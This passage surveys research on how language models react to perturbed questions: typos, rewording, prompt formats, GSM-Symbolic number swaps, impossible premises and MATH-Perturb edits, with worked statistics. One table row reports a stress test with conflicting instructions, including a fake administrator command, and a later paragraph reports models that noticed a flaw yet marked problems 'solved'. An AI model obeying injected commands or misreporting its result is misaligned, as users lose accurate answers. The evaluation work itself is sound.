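In an invariance test, the tester disturbs a written question, for example by rewording it or adding typos, and counts how often the system's output changes. If f(x) is the system's output for the seed x and T is one of the permitted changes, the system passes when

f(T(x)) = f(x)

This condition does not require the answer to be correct. A model that answers "38 pens" to both the seed in the pen example and a misspelt version passes the test, although the shop has 36. Testers therefore usually report accuracy as well.

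### From airline tweets to prompt formats

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, an early and influential method and software tool for such tests, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They adapted the idea from software engineering and tried it on, among other things, commercial programs that classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping two neighbouring letters in a tweet about an airline changed the classification by the Microsoft, Google and Amazon programs in 5.6% to 10.4% of cases. Replacing one place name with another, such as Cuba with Canada, changed it in 7.0% to 20.8%. These tests don't need labelled tweets, because they only compare a program's outputs with each other.

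A program that called every tweet neutral would pass all of these tests. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added tests in which the change should affect the output, and tests that use simple sentences with known answers. Of the three programs, Microsoft's was least affected by typos, but it misclassified every test sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

By 2023, researchers were giving language models their tasks as written prompts, often with a few solved examples. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the format of the prompt, such as the capital letters in the label "Answer" or the punctuation after it. They measured the spread, the highest accuracy from any format minus the lowest. On one task, the spread for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, reached 76 percentage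 points. The median spread was 7.5 points, with ten formats per task. These figures are lower bounds because testing another format can increase the spread but never reduce it. For the same reason, spreads from studies with different numbers of formats are not comparable.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how the answers are scored. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by checking which of the allowed answers it gave the highest probability. With this scoring, Hua and colleagues found that the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% over 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead let the model write out its answers and had a second language model judge whether each one meant the same as the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to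 half a point.

Individual answers still changed between templates. In a sample from six benchmarks that human annotators checked, the model answered 27% of the questions correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others. Average accuracy can hold steady when such changes cancel out, so a tester who cares about consistency has to measure it question by question.

### Twenty-four versions of every question

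Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, did this for nine models, using 100 questions from each of six datasets. The datasets range from IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive, to GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Each question came in 24 versions, made by combining two wordings, two numbers of solved examples, three noise conditions and two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The noise conditions were no noise, spaces replaced with another character, and a string of 70 random characters added at each end.

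Their main measure is output consistency:

output consistency = questions with the same answer in all 24 versions / all questions

This is a strict standard, since one deviating answer in 24 makes a question inconsistent. To see how strict, suppose that a model is right 95% of the time and that its errors fall independently on the different versions. The probability that it gets all 24 versions of a question right is

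0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

At 80% accuracy, the same calculation gives less than half a percent. On IMDB, where the models scored between 95% and 97%, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a chance baseline of 33% to 54%, slightly higher than the rounded accuracies imply. The models' actual figures were 81% to 94%.

Beating this baseline by a wide margin is less impressive than it looks, because errors are rarely independent. A model that always gets 90 of 100 reviews right and guesses on the other ten would be right about 95% of the time, with an output consistency of about 90%, in line with the real results. The comparison with chance mainly shows that a model's errors cluster on a few difficult questions, which most people would have expected.

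Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy explains 92.4% of the variance in output consistency across all combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that models become robust on a task as they master it, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

The 92.4% is due in large part to the choice of datasets. IMDB is easy for every model and GPQA is hard, so accuracy and consistency are both high on IMDB and low on GPQA. For someone choosing between two models for the same task, accuracy is a weaker guide to consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their output consistency was 78% and 56% respectively.

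Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also draw on ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, and report a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness at the level of whole datasets. But across the 14 models tested on FinQA, one of ToRR's datasets, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is about −0.1. The model with the highest robustness score, 63%, was Llama 3.1 8B, which had an accuracy of 4%. ToRR's measure gives higher scores to models whose results vary less, and the results of a model that nearly always fails hardly vary.

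They acknowledge that they tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and only light changes that preserve meaning. The relationship could also be weaker for other kinds of task.

### Does robustness follow from accuracy?

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They altered the wording, spelling and surroundings of questions from eight benchmarks, and tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Their brittleness score is the share of the variance in a model's right and wrong answers that comes from different versions of the same question getting different results, rather than from some questions being harder than others. The score was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They conclude that robustness cannot be inferred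 from average performance.

The two findings are more compatible than they sound, because a model can have a high brittleness score even if few of its answers change. For example, a model that gets every version of 98 questions right and half the versions of two others has an accuracy of 99% and an output consistency of 98%. The total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The two unstable questions contribute 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0050 of variance between versions, so the brittleness score is about 50%. A few unstable questions can account for half the variance when a model makes very few errors.

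The losses of accuracy are harder to reconcile. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, GPT-5 lost an average of 9.3 points under the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, and the small Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.4. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more fragile, and some of the benchmarks are hard enough that GPT-5 may not have mastered them. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows more clearly, on easy problems, that a model with high accuracy can still struggle with misspelling. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o solved 90% of 100 school arithmetic problems, but 70% after some letters had swapped places.

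None of these experiments fully separates the effect of changing a question from the model's own randomness. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and treat their estimate of this effect as an upper bound. Asking the identical question 24 times would also be a useful control for Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' measure, since both of their temperature settings allow some randomness.

### Seven kinds of change at five levels

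A model may cope with one typo but fail when every second word is misspelt. To find where performance breaks down, Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applies its seven families of change at up to five levels each. It starts from the 100 school arithmetic problems that underlie the benchmark GSM-Symbolic. A language model generated 5,673 candidate variants, of which 4,473 passed the checks. For most families, the level is based on how much the text actually changed rather than on the generator's instructions.

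Golsefid defines the magnitude m of a change as the fraction of the character sequence that differs from the seed. Stability is accuracy weighted by magnitude:

Stability = (c₁m₁ + … + cₙmₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose three variants have magnitudes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and a model fails only on the third. Its accuracy is 67%, but its Stability is (0.1 + 0.2)/1.0 = 0.30. If it had failed only on the first, its Stability would have been 0.90. The weights are crude because pasting in a harmless paragraph changes far more characters than deleting the word "not".

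The Collapse Point is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered seeds. For gpt-4o-mini, which gets 89.3% of the seeds right, the threshold is 0.8 × 89.3% = 71.4%. If its accuracy at the five levels of some family were 86%, 80%, 70%, 66% and 60%, its Collapse Point would be level 3. Because the threshold differs between models, an accuracy of 70% would count as a collapse for o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning model, but not for phi4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft whose threshold is 57.8%.

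The table shows the Stability of the four models that Golsefid tested, with the Collapse Point in brackets where there is one. The first row is plain accuracy.

| Change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Rewording | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Misspelling and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
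| Layout | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
| Padding with related material | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
| Question made unanswerable | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

The first five families barely affected the two strongest models. The accuracy of all four models fell sharply under conflicting instructions, which range from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator. Golsefid always counts the answer to the original problem as correct. That is reasonable for a fake command, but a model should arguably follow a new instruction from its user.

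### Is one kind of change as good as another?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that different types of change are largely equivalent and act as arbitrary noise, but Golsefid finds that the type matters a great deal. Their results are consistent for the types of change that both studies tested, since rewording and altered layout did not cause a collapse in any of Golsefid's models. Most of the collapses in the table came from misspelling, plausible but irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test.

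Their statistics also can't support a claim of equivalence. They used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among its possible sources, and found that no single factor, such as wording or temperature, explained more than about 0.5% of the variation in right and wrong answers. But even a six-point gap in accuracy between two wordings could explain only about that much. If models get 78% right with one wording and 72% with the other, for an average of 75%, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the difference between the wordings contributes 0.03² = 0.0009, or about 0.5%. The analysis also pools nine models, so a change that helps some and harms others can appear to have no effect.

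Like the table of robot disturbances, Golsefid's table has no common scale across its rows, so a low score in one row may only mean that the tester applied that change more heavily. Comparing two models on the same variants avoids this problem. Noise hurt phi4-mini much more than padding did, and the reverse was true for gpt-4o-mini. If one type of change had just been harsher, it should have hurt both models more. Golsefid gave phi4-mini slightly different instructions, which could explain part of the reversal.

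*Brittlebench* reports a similar reversal when the multiple-choice questions share a prompt. Padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or blank lines lowered the score of Qwen-8b, an open model from Alibaba, by up to 16.5 points on average, while paraphrasing lowered it by 0.6. For GPT-5, the corresponding drops were 0.8 points with padding and 5.7 with paraphrasing. A test that used only padding would therefore rank GPT-5 as far more robust than Qwen-8b, and using only paraphrases would reverse that ranking.

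So the claim of arbitrary noise may fairly describe mild changes averaged over many models, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to test on a single model. Romanou and colleagues also found that some pairs of changes reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by up to about 45%, much more than either change did alone, and that the order in which they applied the changes affected the result.

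### Questions with an impossible premise

Golsefid's seventh family consists of unanswerable questions, which the model should decline to answer. Its five levels are five types of question. The models recognised 92% to 95% of the questions that lacked essential information and 78% to 90% of those that cited fabricated evidence. The rates were lower for questions about values that nobody can know yet (36% to 74%) and about invented entities (33% to 67%).

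The last type of question has an impossible premise, such as asking how many pens are left after a shop with 36 pens sells 40 of them. The three commercial models flagged only 7% to 8% of these questions and usually did the arithmetic and gave a number, although the prompt had told them not to invent an answer if the scenario was impossible. The more capable o4-mini did no better than gpt-4o-mini. This fits an earlier result in *AbstentionBench* by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), where extra training in reasoning made models 24% less likely to abstain on average.

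Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, suggests that models check a question mainly when they have nothing to calculate with. He added a made-up premise to arithmetic problems that gave no support for it. The premise was either useless for the calculation ("Jones was born in Ohio") or usable ("Jones sells each of them for $3"). Four small and medium-sized open models were 8 to 30 points less likely to object when the premise was usable. In one case, a model given the useless premise pointed out that the problem contained no financial information, but when given the usable premise, it multiplied 14 by $3 without comment.

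Madiraju concedes that accepting a user's stated price can be sensible, and he did not tell the models to reject such premises. Golsefid did give that instruction, which makes the low rates in that study harder to excuse. But Madiraju's premises were unsupported rather than impossible, so his explanation is only a plausible guess about Golsefid's results.

Surprisingly, phi4-mini, the weakest model at arithmetic, flagged 47% of the impossible premises. It may have been better at spotting them, or it may just have been more likely to flag any question, answerable or not. We can't tell which from the published rates, because Golsefid used the prompt with the warning only for unanswerable questions. The scores also come from a language model, gpt-4o-mini, and no human raters checked them.

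Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, control for a model's readiness to give up by pairing each impossible problem with a solvable one. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and the loads make its left end lift by 3.49 mm. The solvable version includes a gauge reading that matches this lift. The impossible version is identical except that the gauge shows the left end moving down by 2.84 mm. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 of the 30 solvable ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

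Newer models have done much better than the four Golsefid tested. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible mechanics problems without any warning that a problem might be flawed. The older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7, although it solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems. GPT-5.5 solved only 16 of those but rejected 28 of the impossible ones, so a model that solved more problems did not necessarily reject more impossible ones. Nobody has shown that the newest models would do as well on Golsefid's arithmetic problems, but the failure that Golsefid found in all four models is clearly not common to all language models.

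Models sometimes notice that a problem is flawed but still fail to reject it. Three other recent models failed to reject a total of 12 impossible problems. In 11 of these cases, according to AI raters and numerical checks, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and still marked the original as "solved". A program that reads only the status would miss this warning, though a person reading the whole reply would see it.

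How the tester asks also affects a model's answers, as Yang and Wang found in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026). When they asked for a full set of engineering quantities, models accepted some beams with loads 10% to 30% beyond the point of collapse. When they asked only whether a design was feasible, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design, including those the models had accepted in full answers, and did not reject any feasible ones.

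## New names and numbers in arithmetic problems

Unlike typos and rewording, new numbers change the right answer to a problem, so a memorised answer no longer works. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) put new names and numbers into school arithmetic problems and concluded that the language models of the time did not genuinely reason. The paper attracted much attention, and later researchers have disputed its statistics and the fairness of its questions.

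### From a problem to a template

Mirzadeh and colleagues started from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one problem, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the solver must find how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

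To make a template, the researchers mark every name and number that can change. Let x, y and z be the three known quantities, t the total and a the answer. The template for this problem has one main condition,

x + y + z + a = t

and a range for each variable. Here x, y and z lie between 5 and 100, a between 85 and 200, and t between 100 and 500. A program draws random values that satisfy the condition, puts them into the text and computes the new answer. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, so the answer is 238 − 148 = 90. Other templates need further conditions, for example that one number divides another so that the answer is whole.

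The solution method stays the same, so this is random perturbation as defined earlier. But people choose the ranges and conditions, and they can choose badly. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked automatically that the original values satisfied each template's conditions, and they read ten samples from every template. They also reread any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. However, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that the toy template can never produce the problem it came from, because the original total of 62 and answer of 14 are both below the permitted ranges.

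### Results for 25 models

The full test has 100 templates with 50 variants each, making 50 sets of 100 questions (5,000 in total). Mirzadeh and colleagues gave them to four OpenAI models and 21 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows some of the results. The first column of figures is accuracy on the 100 seeds, and the last is accuracy on variants with an added irrelevant clause.

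| Model | Seeds | Variants | Variants with added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |

The paper describes a drop for all models, but its full results show a drop for 22 of the 25. The largest, from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, may be a mistake. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same score and standard deviation on the variants, and so do four other such pairs. When other researchers repeated the test, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the seeds and 47.7% on the variants.

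Changing only the names lowered accuracy slightly, changing the numbers lowered it more, and changing both lowered it the most. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the drop.

They were also struck by the variation between the 50 sets. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst sets were about 15 points apart, although they differed only in names and numbers. This is roughly what chance would produce. If each answer has an 82.1% probability of being right, independently of the others, the standard deviation for a set of 100 questions is

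√(0.821 × 0.179 / 100) ≈ 3.8 points

The actual standard deviation was 3.4 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 15 points. The variation does show that the model solved some templates only some of the time. As Ivanova and colleagues argue, this is surprising only if we assume that a model that understands a problem never makes an arithmetic mistake.

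Some versions of the test added steps to the problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. Between the ordinary variants and the hardest version, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 82.1% to 44.8% for Phi-3.5-mini, but rose slightly for o1-preview. Mirzadeh and colleagues read the steepening decline as further evidence that the models do not reason formally, but a longer calculation also gives any solver more chances to make a mistake.

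### An added clause that changes nothing

The largest drops in accuracy came from a separate test, GSM-NoOp, in which each problem contains a statement that looks relevant but has no effect on the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

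Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85% on the seeds to 18% on these questions, the drop of "over 65%" (in percentage points) that made the paper famous. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, several models' scores still did not recover, although some weaker models improved considerably.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. They define logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a novel goal, and they hypothesise that models instead imitate steps from their training data. The results with added clauses support this hypothesis better than those with new names and numbers, which reduced the accuracy of several models little or not at all.

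### How much can 100 seeds show?

A model's score on the seeds comes from only 100 answers. At 90% accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 points either way. Most of the drops in the table are no larger than that.

With 5,000 variants, the same formula gives a margin of only 0.8 points, but this is too optimistic because variants of one template are not independent. A model that can solve the toy problem with one set of numbers can probably solve it with another. If the correlation between two answers from the same template is ρ, then 50 variants of each template are worth

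5,000 / (1 + 49ρ)

independent questions. With ρ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, that is about 196 questions, and the margin grows to 4.2 points. In the extreme case where a model always gets every variant of a template right or every one wrong, 5,000 variants tell us no more than 100 would.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 set scores differed from the seed score, which they treated as exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, the average of the 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a drop of 5.9 points looks very large. But the seed score has a standard error of about 3.2 points. When both errors are included, the drop is only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' preferred assumptions, but they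 do not share those assumptions.

That comparison also doesn't account for each seed having the same template as its variants. If the 100 problems happen to be easy, both scores will be high, so the analysis should compare seeds and variants within each template.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, do this with a mixed model, which is a statistical model that combines an effect common to all the data with effects specific to each group. They reran the main test on 20 of the open models and fitted the following equation to each one's answers:

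log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁V + uₜ

Here p is the probability of a right answer, and V is 0 for a seed and 1 for a variant. The term uₜ represents how much easier or harder template t is than average. It is a random effect, so the analysis treats the 100 templates as a sample from a larger population of possible problems. The effect of interest is b₁, the change from seed to variant.

b₁ is usually reported as an odds ratio. For Phi-3.5-mini this was 0.33, so the odds of a right answer were about a third as high on a variant as on the original. If the model had a 90% chance of solving a template with its original numbers, the odds would fall from 9:1 to about 3:1 on a variant, a 75% chance. To estimate the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues refitted the equation 2,000 times on random selections of whole templates, which kept each template's 51 related answers together.

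### Eight of twenty

Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. If there were no real effect, about one in 20 would pass this threshold by chance. After a correction for having run 20 tests, only the drop for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, remained significant.

Długosz and colleagues conclude that the drop is much less common than Mirzadeh and colleagues implied. But their data don't rule out a drop in the other 12 models, because with 100 seeds a real drop of five points will often not be statistically significant. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. This suggests that the variants were somewhat harder for models of this kind, although the 20 results are not independent, because every model answered the same questions.

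Larger numbers could be one reason. The toy template's number ranges are too high to include its own seed problem, and Długosz and colleagues found a shift towards larger integers across the whole dataset. Mirzadeh and colleagues had examined the number of digits and judged the increase unimportant, partly because two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

Długosz and colleagues measure a question's digit load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the integers in its text. The total is 5.1 for the toy seed, which contains 62, 31, 8 and 9, and 7.4 for the variant with 238, 71, 47 and 30. They add this load to the equation as a second effect. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.74, so the toy variant's extra 2.3 units would roughly halve the odds.

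They also tried four other prompts on the eight models, keeping the questions the same but changing the form of the solved examples. Two prompts used reworded explanations, one of them with headings for the given quantities, the goal and the solution. The other two asked for a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. The table shows where the drop was still significant, before any correction for multiple tests.

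| Model | Seeds | Variants | Significant after allowing for larger numbers? | Other prompts with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | Yes | Both reworded prompts |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | No | None |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | No | None |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | Yes | None |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | No | Simple Python prompt |
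| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | Yes | None |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | No | Simple reworded prompt |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | Yes | None |

### Are larger numbers and prompts enough to explain the drop?

Długosz and colleagues say that larger numbers account for the significance of four of the eight drops. This is accurate, but a drop can lose its significance without shrinking much. Allowing for larger numbers changed gemma-2b's odds ratio only from 0.42 to 0.49, and Phi-3.5-mini's from 0.33 to 0.59. On the equation's logarithmic scale, larger numbers explain about a fifth of the effect for gemma-2b and half for Phi-3.5-mini. The other two cases lie in between.

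Ivanova and colleagues reached a similar view using a different method. They measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition, then used those error rates to estimate how often each model would get all three operations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers and 82.1% with the template's ranges. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's reported drop of 5.9, but it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

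The Python prompts provide the clearest evidence about arithmetic. With the simple Python prompt, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the seeds and 66.6% on the variants, so its 20-point drop disappeared once it no longer had to calculate. It could evidently set up most of the new problems as well as the old ones. A small arithmetic error can also lead to a larger one. On the toy variant, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted the total of 238 from that, and concluded that the problem must contain an error.

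The results with reworded prompts are harder to interpret. Sclar and colleagues had already shown how much a prompt's format can affect accuracy, and here the rewording sometimes lowered accuracy on the seeds too. With the simple rewording, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the seeds fell from 55% to 21%, partly because it gave many empty answers. When a model fails most of the seeds, its accuracy can't fall much further on the variants. Selection also affects the results, because Długosz and colleagues retested only the models with significant drops. Some of those drops will have been large partly by luck, so we should expect smaller ones on a second test whatever the prompt.

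Neither larger numbers nor weak arithmetic seemed to explain the original drop for gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B. Długosz and colleagues attribute it to patterns learned from the training data, but acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to format could produce the same results. If they are right about the training data, these two models fit Mirzadeh and colleagues' account, but this doesn't show that the account holds for language models in general.

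The re-evaluation leaves out the four OpenAI models, because of cost and practicality, and any model released since the original study. It also leaves out the added-clause test and the versions with extra steps. GPT-4o's drop from 94.9% to 63.1% is far too large for the choice of 100 seeds to explain, so the statistical criticism does not affect the paper's strongest result.

### When is a clause irrelevant?

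*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of the test with added clauses, using GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released those questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style. The models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

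However, many of the new clauses were not clearly irrelevant. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change his score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of 945 clauses to be irrelevant, such as a remark that some of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. On those 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop. The models tested included GPT-4o, which had lost 32 points in the original study, so better models cannot be the only reason for the change.

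*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the models reasonably guessed that the questioner had mentioned the extra fact for a purpose. That is plausible for many clauses, but the filter makes the result less decisive than it looks. A language model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have removed clauses that tend to mislead language models as well as those that are really ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two judges agreed only modestly. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which eases this concern, but a panel of people solving the same questions would be a better check.

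Some of the original failures are also hard to see as reasonable guesses. One question gives the prices of some school supplies and asks how much Liam should pay "now", adding that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, last year's price. It is difficult to say how many of the original clauses were this clear without the full set.

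### Invented facts in familiar documents

There are few published results on these arithmetic templates for the strongest 2026 models, and school arithmetic is probably too easy to reveal much about them. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, apply the same idea to longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of every document, replacing the real names, dates and quantities with invented ones.

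Each template has rules about what new versions must preserve. If a document says that 14 casualties included 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order. These rules serve as the set R in the earlier definition of an analogy. New numbers come from restricted intervals around the old ones, which avoids the most obvious problem with the toy template. An AI system drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

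Nine models were given the documents and answered the questions. On questions that needed reasoning and whose answers changed with the facts, all nine scored significantly lower on the invented documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop for one type of question was 15.7 points, for the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inferences that were not mainly about numbers or dates. Over all the questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, so its error rate rose by a factor of nearly 1.8, from 4.33% to 7.70%.

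More reasoning did not remove the gap. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole documents, so they account for questions on the same text being dependent.

The gap seems to be related to whether models know the answer, or the facts behind it, and not just to invented names making a text harder to read. On reasoning questions with the same answer in the real and invented versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse with the invented names.

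Tighidet and colleagues therefore checked whether the models were reciting real facts. Of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented documents, only 1.0% to 3.2% matched the real answer. They conclude that the models do not fail mainly through direct recall. The figures support that, but recall could still have helped on the real documents. A model that misreads a passage about Apollo may still answer correctly by using memorised facts about the programme. The invented version gives no cue to those facts, so the same misreading would lead to an ordinary mistake instead of the real answer.

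Documents with only some of the facts replaced are more revealing, because they still contain real names that could prompt a model to recall memorised facts. Accuracy fell as the share of invented entities rose towards half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict between facts the model memorised and those in the document.

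## Small edits that make the familiar method fail

Catching a solver that applies a familiar method without checking that it fits requires problems that resemble the seed but need a different calculation, like the growing boxes in the pen example. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote competition problems of this kind and paired each with a variant of the same seed that the old method still solves.

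### Two edits to each problem

The seed problems come from MATH, a benchmark of problems from American high-school competitions. The best models could already solve more than 90% of it, so Huang and colleagues used only its hardest level. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds produced a simple edit and a hard edit of each seed. The simple edit had to leave the problem solvable by the same method, while the hard edit had to make that method fail and require a more difficult one. Both had to change the answer while changing as little text as possible.

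Most simple edits change numbers, but the hard edits are more varied. Some raise the degree of a polynomial so that it no longer factorises easily, or make a number so large that checking every case by hand becomes impractical. Others remove a condition, such as symmetry, that made the seed easy.

The students rechecked their own work, and a second student independently confirmed each answer. Huang and colleagues then reread every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the answer key, so mistakes in the key are unlikely to explain that model's errors. They kept 279 seeds, each with both variants. Of these, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set.

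To measure how close the variants are to their seeds, Huang and colleagues counted character edits and compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They also used each variant as a search query and ranked all 279 seeds by how similar their embeddings were to it. If the variant's own seed comes in position r, the query scores 1/r, and the average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank. It was 0.995 for the simple variants and 0.986 for the hard ones. If 271 hard variants found their seed first and the other eight found it second, the average would be

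(271 × 1 + 8 × ½) / 279 ≈ 0.986

so the hard variants resemble their seeds almost as closely as the simple ones do. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* classes the two edits as two intensities of one kind of change. That seems wrong, because a hard edit is not a larger dose of a simple edit. It changes about as much text but alters the structure of the problem.

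### Three speakers at a round table

One seed has ten people sitting around a round table, three of whom are chosen at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats? There are

10 × 9 × 8 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

possible groups of three. Each consecutive group has one person in the middle, and any of the ten people could be that person, so there are 10 such groups. The probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

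In the hard variant, the three people give their presentations in a specific order. The first and second presenters must have been sitting next to each other, and so must the second and third. Order matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. The second presenter must have sat between the other two, which allows 10 choices, and those two can present in either order. That gives 20 successful outcomes and a probability of 20/720 = 1/36.

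Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, stated both conditions correctly. It then concluded that all three people must sit consecutively, and answered 1/12. Sitting consecutively is necessary but not sufficient, because if the person in the middle speaks first, the second and third speakers are not neighbours.

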